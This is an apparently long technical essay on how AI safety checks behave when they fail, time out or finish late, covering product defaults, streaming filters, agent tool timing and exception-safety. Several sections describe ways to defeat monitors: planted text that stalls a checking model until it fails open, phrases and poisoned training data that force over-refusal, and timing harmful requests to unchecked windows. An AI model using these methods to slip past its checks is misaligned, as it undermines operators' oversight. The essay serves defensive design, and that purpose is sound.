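MITRE classes failing open as a defect, *CWE-636*, in its Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of software and hardware flaws. The entry covers products designed to fall back after an error to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and save on administration and support, and warns that the weakness gives administrators a false sense of security.

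MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally uses a table of device locations to send each message only to the device it is meant for. When the table overflows, some switches start sending every message to every device. This keeps the network running, but an attacker can flood the table with false entries to cause the overflow and then read other people's traffic. MITRE suggests limiting the entries for each connection, so that one overloaded part of the switch does not change how the rest behaves.

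It is hard to tell how common the weakness is. By August 2026, GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 129 vulnerabilities. One was an advisory about the AI agent OpenClaw, whose handlers for a chat service could fail open when a message lacked its channel type. That advisory had already been withdrawn as a duplicate, so the count is partly inflated. But the count is probably too low overall, because MITRE notes that people rarely report design flaws publicly, since such flaws are hard to fix.

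The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of the main security risks in web applications, added a category called Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) explains that the category covers applications that fail to prevent an unusual situation, fail to notice it, or respond to it badly. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* gives failing open as an example and recommends failing closed.

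MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the new category, including division by zero and error messages that reveal sensitive information, so the category does not show that failing open is itself one of the ten biggest risks. Several of the other weaknesses do matter for early exits, such as uncaught errors, unchecked results and poor clean-up after an error.

The older principles don't settle the question for AI either. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to stored information, where there is a definite answer to whether a person may read a file. A check on a model's reply makes a judgement, and refusing every reply it fails to judge mostly means refusing good ones. Saltzer and Schroeder also counted denial of use, in which an intruder stops legitimate users from reaching their information, as one of three kinds of security violation, so a check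 that shuts everyone out is a security problem by their own definition. They described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and on their view a designer may fail open after establishing that the resulting trouble is unimportant or dealt with elsewhere. That is a fair standard, but a product's default also applies to customers who have never considered whether that is true for them.

### What products do by default

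OpenAI's Guardrails is a code library that adds safety checks to model calls. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* as of November 2025, a check that fails to run, for instance because its model's name was mistyped, is marked by default as not triggered, just like a check that runs and finds nothing wrong. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead when a check fails to run.

OpenAI calls the permissive default mode "Fail-Safe" and the strict alternative "Fail-Secure", but Saltzer and Schroeder use "fail-safe default" to mean refusal. A developer who chose "Fail-Safe" based on the older meaning would get the permissive mode when they wanted the strict one.

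Claude Code hooks report their decision mainly through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero means success and 2 means block. With almost any other code, including 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, the action goes ahead, so a policy script that crashes usually doesn't block it. A hook that runs before a tool call also fails to block the action if it times out, or if it never starts because of a typo in its file path. Anthropic warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block an action.

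Since version 2.1.295, users can set a hook's `onFailure` option to "block", so that a crash, a timeout or unreadable output stops the action. The option works for hooks that run a command or contact a web address. It has no effect on hooks that run when Claude is about to finish, because blocking at that point means sending Claude back to work and, as Anthropic points out, Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. If the hook were permanently broken, the agent might never be allowed to finish. To make a check fail closed, a designer first has to decide which outcome is safe, and in this case the safe outcome is letting the agent stop.

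Some Claude Code hooks block on failure even when the option isn't set. If a hook times out while checking a switch to another model, the switch doesn't happen. On Windows, a failed hook can block a tool call if Git Bash is missing. Once the user installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds it, the same hook with the same settings no longer blocks when it fails. Few people would expect installing a developer tool to loosen a safety check. Anthropic documents this behavior and recommends setting the option explicitly.

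LiteLLM is a gateway, software that passes requests from applications to models from many companies. Its *Generic Guardrail API* describes how to connect an outside check to the gateway, with two settings for failures. `unreachable_fallback` applies when the gateway can't reach the check or gets no reply in time, and `fail_on_error` covers any error, including a garbled reply. By default, the gateway refuses the request in both cases. LiteLLM's developers say they chose this default because a guardrail is usually a security control, and they advise failing open (letting requests through unchecked) only where availability matters more than security. If an operator does so, the gateway logs every request that skips the check at the highest severity, and the operator can set an alarm on those entries.

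Other checks on the same gateway have different defaults. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a check that scores each conversation between 0 and 1 for likely violations and fails open by default. The gateway treats a missing score, a score above 1, or a score that arrives with an error flag as a failed check. It then lets the request through and records that the guardrail failed to respond.

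Two more integrations refuse by default. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a check that produces an error when it fails, so unscanned content never reaches the model. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a check from Palo Alto Networks that operators can set to continue when the service is unavailable, but a configuration error always blocks. This distinction seems sensible because an overloaded server often recovers by itself, while a wrong setting doesn't.

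Another check for the gateway, sold by Fiddler, has two layers with opposite defaults. If the gateway can't reach Fiddler's server, it refuses the request. If it reaches the server but a detector there times out, the request passes unless the operator has changed a separate setting. An operator who has read only about the outer layer could reasonably believe the whole check fails closed.

| Check | Default when it gives no verdict | How to change the default |
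|---|---|---|
| Microsoft content filter (2025) | Completes unfiltered, with an error object | The application can reject the reply |
| OpenAI Guardrails library (2025) | Continues | Turn on strict mode |
| Claude Code hooks (2026) | Most actions continue to the permission rules | Set `onFailure` to "block" |
| LiteLLM, generic check (2026) | Refuses | Two settings, one narrow and one broad |
| Gray Swan Cygnal (2026) | Continues and logs the failure | Set `fail_open` to false |
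| Prisma AIRS | Refuses | Can continue, except after a configuration error |
| Vigil Guard | Refuses | Can continue if the check is unreachable |
| Fiddler | Refuses if unreachable, continues if a detector fails | One setting for each layer |

These defaults don't follow a common rule, and a company that combines several of the products will have some checks that fail open and some that fail closed. The only reliable way to tell them apart is to break each check on purpose and see whether the system continues or stops. Anthropic suggests testing its own hooks this way, by leaving the script missing, asking for a harmless command and seeing whether Claude Code blocks it.

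### Ten harmful requests, or ten thousand

An invented example gives a sense of the stakes. A service receives 10 million requests a day, and its check is absent for 0.1% of them. If it fails open, 10,000 requests a day go unchecked. If 0.1% of all requests are harmful, about 10 of the unchecked ones are:

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10

Failing closed would stop those 10 harmful requests but also refuse 9,990 harmless ones. On these numbers, it is the better policy only if one harmful request does more than 999 times as much damage as one mistaken refusal. That is almost certainly true when the worst outcome is a stolen account, but it may not be when the worst outcome is a rude reply.

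How much each refusal matters depends on how the failures are spread. If they are scattered, a refused customer can ask again and will usually get an answer. If they come as one outage, failing closed takes the whole service down, and asking again doesn't help until the outage ends. At a steady rate of traffic, an outage covering 0.1% of a day's requests lasts about 86 seconds.

The figure of 10 is much less certain than the figure of 10,000, because it depends on the assumption that harmful requests are no more likely than others to go unchecked. That could be wrong even if nobody is trying to make the check fail. Attempts to get round a model's rules tend to be long and convoluted, and such inputs take longer to check and probably time out more often. If harmful requests were ten times as likely as others to go unchecked, about 100 a day would get through.

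An attacker who can time harmful requests to coincide with failed checks can get far more of them through than the original estimate of 10 a day. This service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and leaves 10,000 requests unchecked. In the worst case these are the same requests, and failing open lets all 10,000 harmful ones through. The operator's uptime figures would be the same whether or not an attacker had timed the requests.

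### When the check itself takes the service down

Much of the disruption from stopping is self-inflicted. In Anthropic's suggested test, with blocking switched on, a missing script stops the agent from running even `ls`, which only lists the files in a folder. A mistyped path in a shared settings file could block a whole team's agents at once. When an output check gives no answer, the gateway already has a good reply from the model, and failing closed replaces that reply with an error.

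Attackers can also bring the check down. Many agents now use a second language model as their check. It reads the proposed action and everything the agent has seen, and often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that text planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, can make the checking model reason for far longer than it needs to. They developed the text using one open model, and it worked unchanged on eight others, including models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The checks produced 13 to 63 times their normal output, compared with at most 1.2 times for six earlier methods of wasting a model's computing time.

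The team then attacked four working agent systems. At worst, the check took 18 times as long as usual for an agent operating a desktop computer, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web-browsing agent and 148 times in a system of several agents. At 148 times, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. The agents in that last system shared one checking service with a single queue, so one planted document also delayed agents that had never read it.

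Zhou and colleagues found that a time limit on the check, the natural defence, only changes the form of the damage. If the check times out without a verdict, the system either fails open, which lets the action through unchecked, or fails closed, which denies service to legitimate users. The same planted text can therefore cause either outcome, depending on the operator's setting, which the attacker doesn't need to change. Filters placed in front of the check missed the text, which reads like ordinary safety analysis, and more capable checking models sometimes reasoned for even longer.

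A limit is still useful because it caps how much time one document can take from everyone else. The peak slowdowns come from text that the researchers optimised to cause them, so they do not show how often agents meet similar text in ordinary use. But an attacker only needs a page that the agent will read, without an account on the system or access to the check.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied a different way to deny service, in which the check finishes but gives the wrong verdict. They found innocuous-looking phrases of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, an openly available checking model, block more than 97% of the user requests they were added to. In a separate experiment, 20 corrupted training examples were enough to make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

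This attack is harder to carry out. The attacker has to get the phrase into the victim's own requests, for example by altering a settings file on their computer, or tamper with the model's training. Someone who can alter the file could break the program instead, although Zhang and colleagues point out that a stream of refusals is less conspicuous. The choice between continuing and stopping matters only when the check gives no verdict. A completed refusal is a verdict, so the program would obey it under either policy. Switching to fail open therefore doesn't help these victims, because it can prevent only the denial of service that comes from missing verdicts.

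### Choosing by the severity of the action

A system can have different policies for different actions. If its safety check is down, the shop's assistant could keep looking up parcels, hold refunds until the check recovers, and refuse to change account addresses.

The arithmetic supports dividing things up this way. Let *p* be the share of unchecked requests that are harmful, *H* the damage one of them does, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Stopping is better when

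*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

An operator can't know *p*, because an attacker may be able to raise it, as in the jump from 10 to 10,000. *H* is easier to estimate, and it differs enormously between a parcel lookup and a refund. A cautious operator can therefore assume that every unchecked action of a given kind is harmful, and let that kind continue only if the business could bear the result. Otherwise the action should wait, which usually does little harm before the commit point, when a refund, for example, is still a draft.

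Some products already let users choose what happens when a particular check fails. A Claude Code user can set `onFailure` separately for each hook, so a hook that inspects shell commands can block when it fails while one that formats code does not. LiteLLM's developers likewise recommend leaving the generic check set to refuse requests when it gives no answer, wherever it is a hard security boundary.

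A system can also retry the check before deciding whether to continue or stop. LiteLLM can retry up to five times when a check times out or loses its connection, though by default it doesn't retry at all. A single retry would cut the example's 10,000 missing verdicts a day to 10 if failures were independent. They often aren't, because an outage usually lasts longer than a request, so LiteLLM doesn't retry when the check's server refuses the connection. Each retry also gets the full time limit, so a five-second limit with one retry can mean a ten-second wait, and a document designed to stall the check may stall the retry too.

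When repeating a check would not work, a different one may. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* shows how to run a quick filter first and pass the request to a stricter one if the first fails. The two should not depend on the same server or model, or one fault may disable both. A simple set of written rules is a robust backup because it needs no model or long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues consider such rules fast and predictable but unable to judge an action in context. They also consider them easy to evade when they look for forbidden words. That objection is weaker if the rules list the few actions that may continue and hold everything else, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to an outage.

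Sorting by severity works better for actions than for text. A developer can label the refund tool as severe in advance, and the label still holds when every check is down. Nobody can label a reply before the model writes it, and the check that would have judged its harm is unavailable, so the operator has to rely on something cruder, such as who the users are. Tool labels also need care. Looking up an order changes nothing, but it does harm if the assistant looks up a stranger's order and reads out the address. A lookup should therefore continue unchecked only if something other than the safety check restricts it to the customer's own orders.

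## Releasing output and starting actions before the check has finished

A safety check can run correctly and still return its verdict too late. Many AI services display a reply, or let an agent begin work, while the check is still running. This saves the user time if the verdict is allow, but if it is deny, the user has already read the text or the agent has already used a tool.

People who favour starting early argue that it saves time. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calls a checking model "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost but no feature that users asked for. Nearly all requests are harmless, so nearly all of the waiting ends in approval. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, addresses complaints that replies from Microsoft's Azure service arrive slowly and in big chunks.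 Some users reported fixing this by switching the content filter to a mode that shows text before checking it.

The case for waiting until the check finishes is that nobody can take back what a system has released. Software can delete a paragraph from a screen, but not from a reader's memory or a screenshot. Cryptographers reasoned the same way when they recommended that devices check each signature before sending it.

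### Buffered and asynchronous streaming

With buffered streaming, the default on Azure, the service holds each chunk of text in a buffer until the content filter has checked it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service then either releases the chunk or returns an error in its place. This repeats until the reply ends, so the text appears in bursts.

A smaller buffer lets a gateway reject a bad reply sooner but may require more calls to the safety check. Kong's gateway can send replies to Amazon's safety checks, and Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives the example of a 50-token buffer (a token is a word or part of a word). Bifrost, another gateway, holds the whole stream until the model has finished whenever Amazon's check applies to the output, so the user gets no benefit from streaming.

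With asynchronous streaming, the service displays each token at once and the filter follows behind. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the text that broke the rules, and Microsoft was still making that promise in April 2026. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and a token averages four characters, the reader can see harmful text for this long before the signal arrives:

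1,000 ÷ (100 × 4) = 2.5 seconds

Because the guarantee is measured in characters, the text stays visible for longer when the model is slower. At 10 tokens a second, the same 1,000-character window lasts 25 seconds. It holds around 170 English words, enough for a home address, a password or a short set of instructions.

In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the model starts to write them, and the filter then blocks the reply as protected material. The filter's result covers characters 65 to 1,056, so up to 991 characters may have reached the screen before the block. Microsoft warns that text flagged after release may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims, so customers take on some legal risk in return for faster output.

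In another sample stream, the user asks what colour is and gets a harmless answer, but the last verdict arrives after the message that marks the reply as finished. An application that stops reading at that message would miss the verdict on the final stretch of text, even without an interruption.

Amazon offers the same choice on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The default, synchronous mode scans text before sending it. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, and they may contain inappropriate content until the scan completes. If the scan finds any, the service blocks the chunks that follow. AWS gives no figure comparable to Microsoft's 1,000 characters for how far the scan can lag behind the output. Customers who switch to asynchronous mode for speed also lose the masking of sensitive information,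 presumably because masking a phone number only works before someone has seen it.

### What an early exit leaves behind

If the user presses stop or the connection drops after a harmful sentence appears but before the filter has reached it, the check may never return a result. The text is still on the screen and may also be in the saved history.

Both companies document the risk that unchecked text will appear on the user's screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications read the filter's messages and redact text where necessary. But those messages travel over the connection that has just closed, so the application on the user's device would have to hide the unchecked text without waiting for an instruction.

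Neither company explains what should happen to the saved history, perhaps because the customer's application usually keeps it. If the application saves text as it arrives, the harmful partial reply enters the history, and the model reads it with the user's next message. Microsoft describes its chat input filter as looking for harmful content in the latest user message, so an old reply from the model may never be checked again. Developers can prevent this by using `check_offset`, a number in the filter's messages that shows how much text the filter has fully judged. If a reply ends early, the application can save the text up to that point and either discard the rest or mark it as unjudged.

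Neither Microsoft nor AWS specifies what happens to the check when a connection drops, which is the largest gap in the documentation. The filter could finish and record a verdict that nobody receives, or it could stop along with the request. If it stops, the operator has no record that the model wrote anything harmful, and a user who regularly disconnects early would look like someone with a bad connection. Microsoft does specify that when a reply is blocked, the customer pays for the prompt and for every token generated before the block.

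Buffered streaming avoids most of this. When the user stops the output, everything on the screen has passed the filter, and the service can discard whatever is still in the buffer. This protection depends on the exit path discarding that text. Clean-up code commonly empties a buffer by sending its contents onward so that no data is lost, which here would release the unchecked text.

### Checks that judge unfinished text

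Both kinds of streaming need a check that can judge a reply before it is complete. Most checking models are trained on whole replies and do badly on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on complete replies. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, and 37% of the same replies when it judged them as they came in.

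Their alternative, the streaming content monitor, scores every token as it arrives. The team built a training set of 29,000 exchanges with labels on individual words. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled the words in them that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful. During training, a second component judged the complete reply, and the team penalised the monitor when the two disagreed. This taught the monitor to account for how a reply would probably continue.

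The operator chooses how many harmful tokens the monitor must find before it stops the reply. With a threshold of one, the monitor caught about 99% of harmful replies, but 16% of the replies it stopped were harmless. With a threshold of ten, it caught 91%, and only about 2% of the stopped replies were harmless. Li and colleagues suggest a low threshold for filtering children's content and a higher one for customer service.

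Qwen3Guard-Stream, an openly available check, is instead trained to find the first token at which a reply has become unsafe. It counts a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe judgements in a row, which protects against a single stray judgement. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, compared it with their own model, StreamGuard, which forecasts harm in the rest of the reply, before it is written. For each unfinished reply in the training data, they had four models write four endings each, scored all 16 results for harm and took the average. An opening that usually leads to a harmful reply therefore gets a high score early.

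In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. Their check runs at the end of each sentence and covers the whole reply so far.

| Check | How early it catches harm | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming content monitor (Li and colleagues) | After 18% of the text, on average | 2.8% | 2.3% |
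| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict 8B version (Kavumba and colleagues) | 89.9% by the end of the harmful sentence | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B version (Kavumba and colleagues) | 92.6% by the end of the harmful sentence | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| SentGuard (Yu and colleagues) | 90.5% within the reply's first two sentences | 2.6% after six sentences | 7.4% |

Only the two middle rows come from the same tests, so the table can't be used to rank all four. The tests differ especially in how they measure timing. Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard-Stream and found that it caught an average of about 70% of harmful replies within two sentences, counting from the start of the reply. Kavumba and colleagues, who reported 89.9%, counted from the harmful sentence, which may come later.

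Even an "early" catch can come after the user has seen part of the reply. The harmful replies in Li and colleagues' data averaged about 416 words, so 18% of a reply is roughly 75 words, and a service that displayed text immediately would have shown them all. Kavumba and colleagues count a catch as on time if it comes by the end of the harmful sentence, but if the check runs asynchronously, the user may have seen the whole sentence by then.

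False alarms are a particular problem for these checks because they judge each reply many times. If a check wrongly flags a harmless reply 0.5% of the time at each sentence, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 7.7% of 16-sentence replies:

1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 0.077

In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, 10,000 of them harmful, SentGuard would cut off about 740,000 harmless replies a day if it flagged 7.4% of them. The true figure would probably be much lower, because harmless replies on sensitive subjects are much more common in safety benchmarks than in ordinary traffic. Catching harm sooner tends to mean flagging more harmless replies. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 endings instead of the average, it caught 95.1% of harmful replies on time but flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. A larger general-purpose model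 doesn't solve this either. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5, with no special training for the task, caught about 66% of harmful replies within two sentences and flagged about 18% of harmless ones.

An operator could pause the display after an early alarm while a slower check runs on the whole reply. Yu and colleagues' check can also return "uncertain", and the operator can then either keep watching or step in.

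An "allow" verdict on unfinished text is provisional. Li and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages communities, then, after the word "However", gives a step-by-step guide. A good check would correctly pass the first sentences. Buffering therefore guarantees that the user never sees text the check has already flagged, but not that the released text belongs to a harmless reply.

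### How long the wait is

Buffering adds less delay than its critics suggest if the check and the model run simultaneously. In Yu and colleagues' design, the check runs on one sentence while the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. The service displays each sentence once it has passed.

They estimated the delay by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with a 36-millisecond check on each piece. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the reply. Letting the model keep writing during the checks added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At those speeds the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a piece, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready, and only the last check adds delay. At 320 tokens a second the checks couldn't keep up, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

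At 100 tokens a second, the whole reply takes 1.6 seconds to write. Pausing for each check adds 36% to that time, and overlapping the checks with the writing adds about 2%. The user would also see the first piece after about 0.14 seconds, instead of seeing the reply word by word from the start. That seems a small delay to accept to avoid showing up to 2.5 seconds of unchecked text.

Kavumba and colleagues' measurements also support waiting for the check. Their checks took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on size. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds to write each token, and the 70-billion version took 99.2. Even the slowest check therefore took slightly less time than the faster model needed to write one token.

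All of these figures would probably be higher in a working product. Yu and colleagues' delays come from a simulation, and Kavumba and colleagues measured each model on its own hardware. Artificial Analysis timed most of its checking models on the machine that ran them, with one request at a time, and had them judge only prompts. A busy service adds queues, and a check run by another company adds network delay. If that delay were 100 milliseconds, SentGuard's check would take 136 milliseconds per piece and would fall behind a model writing 100 tokens a second. Doubling the size of the pieces would let it keep up, but the first sentence would appear later.

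Operators can also shorten the wait by running several checks at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slowest one, as NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* shows. If users mainly object to text arriving in chunks, AI SDK recommends a function that smooths the display without changing the filter.

Waiting for the check is much harder to justify when the checking model writes out its reasoning, which can take seconds per verdict. Few people would put up with a reply that paused for two seconds after each sentence. Slow checks are better suited to an agent's actions, because there are fewer verdicts to wait for and an action that runs before its verdict arrives can do more damage than a sentence shown too early.

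### Agents that start before the input check ends

OpenAI's Agents SDK starts its input check and its agent at the same time by default. The SDK's *Guardrails* documentation warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the check rejects the input.

Suppose someone sends the shop's assistant a fraudulent refund request. The model finishes writing the tool call after 0.6 seconds, and the tool sends the refund immediately. The check takes one second to detect the fraud, so it halts the run after the refund has passed its commit point.

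In April 2025 a developer, rach (2025), asked on GitHub why the agent didn't wait for the check to finish. A maintainer answered that running both at once reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress by the time the check passes. Anyone who wanted the check to finish first could run it in their own code before starting the agent.

Issue 991 in the project's bug tracker, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, described a worse problem. adeelmc reported that version 0.1.0 kept running tools after the check had denied the input and the SDK had raised an error. The default explains only why tools run before a verdict. The developer who received the error had good reason to believe that the agent had stopped.

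OpenAI's developers dealt with the two problems separately. For tools that run too early, pull request 1986 added a setting called `run_in_parallel`, released in the 0.5 series. The input check and the model still run at the same time by default, but turning the setting off makes the SDK wait for the check to finish before it calls the model. RVV-karma, who documented the setting in November 2025, recommended turning it off to save money and prevent race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

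Fixes for tools that keep running after a denial came in separate releases. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0* lists a fix that cancels the model's task when a parallel check denies the input. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists another, for streamed runs, that stops tools from executing once the SDK detects the denial. Returning an error to the caller doesn't stop work already under way, so the developers had to add a stop for each part of the agent that could still be running. Neither fix can reverse a refund issued before the check finished.

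Waiting for the input check prevents that refund, but it protects only the start of a run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If an agent in the middle reads a web page with hidden instructions and makes a harmful tool call, neither check covers the call. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. AWS describes a similar arrangement for another framework, Strands Agents, with one check on a tool's parameters before the tool runs and another on its result.

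The SDK's tool checks can block a call before it runs, but they apply only to tools that developers define as functions. They don't cover some of the tools most capable of doing damage, the built-in ones that run shell commands, operate a computer or apply patches to files. OpenAI recommends pausing the run for a person's approval before shell commands and other sensitive actions.

Holding back the tool also preserves most of the time saved by running the check in parallel. Nothing passes its commit point until a tool runs, so the model can start immediately and only the tool has to wait for the verdict. An honest customer's refund would go out at 1 second instead of 0.6, but making the model wait as well would push it to 1.6 seconds. If the model took longer than a second to write the call, holding the tool would add no delay.

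Even a tool that only looks things up may have to wait for the check to finish. A web search sends its search terms to another company, and denying the search afterwards can't undo that.

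## The case for steps that either finish or leave no trace

Holding back a tool until its safety check finishes protects one action, but many tasks need two. Suppose the shop's assistant is supposed to refund a customer $40 and then email her to explain, but the run stops after the refund. She has her money but no explanation, and the shop's records may not mention the refund. If someone runs the task again, she may get a second $40 refund.

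Software engineers dealt with half-finished work long before agents existed. Their ideal is the strong guarantee, under which an operation either finishes or has no effect, so nobody has to work out how far an interrupted operation got.

### Three guarantees

The vocabulary comes from the programming language C++, where a function that can't continue throws an exception. This error signal ends the function and passes up through its callers until some code handles it. In *Exception-Safety in Generic Components*, Abrahams recalls that many programmers treated exceptions as "a mysterious attack on otherwise correct code". He instead defined three guarantees that code can provide about what happens when an exception interrupts it.

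| Guarantee | Definition | If the refund run stops halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Invariants still hold and no resources leak | The order record is valid, but it may or may not show the refund |
| Strong | The operation completes or leaves the program's state exactly as it was | The order record shows the whole change or none of it |
| No-throw | The operation always completes | Impossible for a payment or an email, but possible for a small step in memory |

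Abrahams admits that the basic guarantee is less useful than it looks. A record can have many valid states, and after a failure the program can't assume the record is in any particular one.

The usual way to get the strong guarantee is to work on a copy. For the order record, the program would do the following:

1. Copy the record.
2. Make every change that could fail on the copy, such as setting the status to "refunded" and adding a line to the history.
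3. Swap the copy for the original in one step that cannot fail.

An interruption during the first two steps leaves the original untouched, and the program discards the copy. The swap can't fail because it only changes which of two existing records the program uses. Smart cards use the same method to survive being pulled out of a reader.

The drawback is the extra copying. Adding an item near the end of a long list normally moves only a few items, but this method copies them all. The C++ standard library therefore offers only the basic guarantee for some operations. An order record is small enough to copy every time, but a coding agent's whole workspace may not be.

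### Clean-up code can be interrupted too

Copies, locks and connections need clearing up when a step ends early. C++ automatically runs an object's clean-up code, called its destructor, when the function that created the object ends, whether it returns normally or throws an exception. Python's `finally` blocks and Go's `defer` statements work similarly. A programmer can then write the clean-up once instead of repeating it at every exit, of which Joshi counted 62 in one function. None of this clean-up runs if the process crashes.

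Automatic clean-up ensures that the clean-up code runs, but that code can still do the wrong thing. In the ChatGPT exposure, it returned the cancelled request's connection to the pool. It should have closed the connection, because a reply was still on the way.

Clean-up also has to survive a second interruption. Suppose a user presses stop, the program starts marking the refund as "outcome unknown", and the user presses stop again. If the second stop cancels the clean-up, the record stays wrong. Abrahams requires the no-throw guarantee for most destructors, and for any step that undoes an earlier one, because the program has no other way to recover if the undo fails.

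A step that contacts a server can't guarantee that it will either finish or leave no trace. Shielding a clean-up step of this kind from further cancellation could leave it waiting forever on a dead server, so it needs its own time limit, which can also end it early. It is safer to save a note of what still needs doing before contacting the server.

Abrahams tested his library by making an operation fail at the first possible point, then the second, and so on until it completed. After each failure, the test checked the invariants and, for the strong guarantee, compared the data with a copy made beforehand. He had often seen error-handling code run for the first time in a product already on sale and crash.

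### What Java and Python changed

Java originally let one thread, a strand of execution within a program, stop another with a method called `Thread.stop`. Threads that share an object take turns by locking it while they update it. `Thread.stop` released every lock the stopped thread held, even if that thread was halfway through an update. Other threads could then use what OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) calls a "damaged" object, with effects that could be subtle and hard to detect. The thread also stopped silently, so the user had no warning. Java's developers first discouraged the method and later removed its ability to stop a thread.

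Releasing the locks was a kind of automatic clean-up, and it spread the damage. Keeping them locked would have left other threads waiting forever. Only the interrupted code had the information needed to finish or undo its update, which is the reason for cooperative cancellation. The SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, also warns in a coding rule that a forced stop can skip clean-up and leak critical resources, though it rates the severity as low.

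But code can discard a request to stop, as in the Kafka bug, and Python once made this mistake easy. Python's standard library for running many tasks at once cancels a task by raising an exception inside it. Before version 3.8, released in 2019, that exception was classed as an ordinary error. Programmers often wrap risky code in a handler that catches any ordinary error, logs it and tries again, and such a handler would also catch and discard the cancellation. Python's developers now class cancellations separately, so a general handler lets them through.

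A handler that catches every exception still swallows a cancellation. Many agent frameworks turn a tool's errors into text for the model. If a framework treats a cancellation as a tool error, the model receives a message that the refund tool failed and may well call it again.

### The outages that error handling caused

The two languages' histories show that experienced developers got these paths wrong, but not how much harm resulted. For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data across many machines, including Redis, the data store involved in the ChatGPT exposure. They read the reports, logs and code for each failure, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

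Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software reported a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing.

Many of the mistakes were basic. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the handler was empty, only wrote a log entry, shut down the whole cluster in response to an overly broad class of errors, or contained a comment such as "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the handler would have exposed the faulty logic. Yuan and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the simple patterns. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, whose developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

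The sample has only 48 catastrophic failures, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The figure also doesn't show how often a mishandled error leads to a catastrophe, because the team started from the failures and worked backwards. It is more direct evidence for testing the exit paths than for the strong guarantee, since an empty handler may not provide even the basic guarantee.

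### An email cannot be rolled back

The main objection to the engineers' view is that the strong guarantee covers only what the program controls, not effects that have passed their commit point. An agent is useful largely because it acts outside its own memory.

In one of Abrahams's examples, a program keeps the same items in two structures, adding each item to the first and then to the second. If the second addition fails, the program removes the item from the first. This works because the removal cannot fail. The refund and the email are also two steps that should either both take effect or leave no trace, but neither has an undo that is certain to work. Charging the customer's card again can fail, and the email cannot be unsent.

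Database researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s. A booking that takes an hour can't lock a whole flight while the customer decides. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such work into short transactions T₁, T₂ and so on, and pairing each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees that either the whole series runs or the completed part runs and is followed by its compensations in reverse:

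T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensation does not restore the old state. If T₁ reserved a seat, C₁ subtracts one from the number of reservations, because other customers may have booked in the meantime and writing back the earlier number would erase their bookings. Others can also see the half-finished state before C₁ runs, which the strong guarantee would not allow.

Garcia-Molina and Salem planned for interruptions that occur while compensating transactions are undoing earlier steps. The system logs the decision to abort before acting on it, so that it can finish the remaining work after a crash. A program may not issue an abort from inside a compensating transaction. If a bug makes a compensation fail repeatedly, they suggest having alternative code ready or calling in a programmer, which they admit is inelegant but practical.

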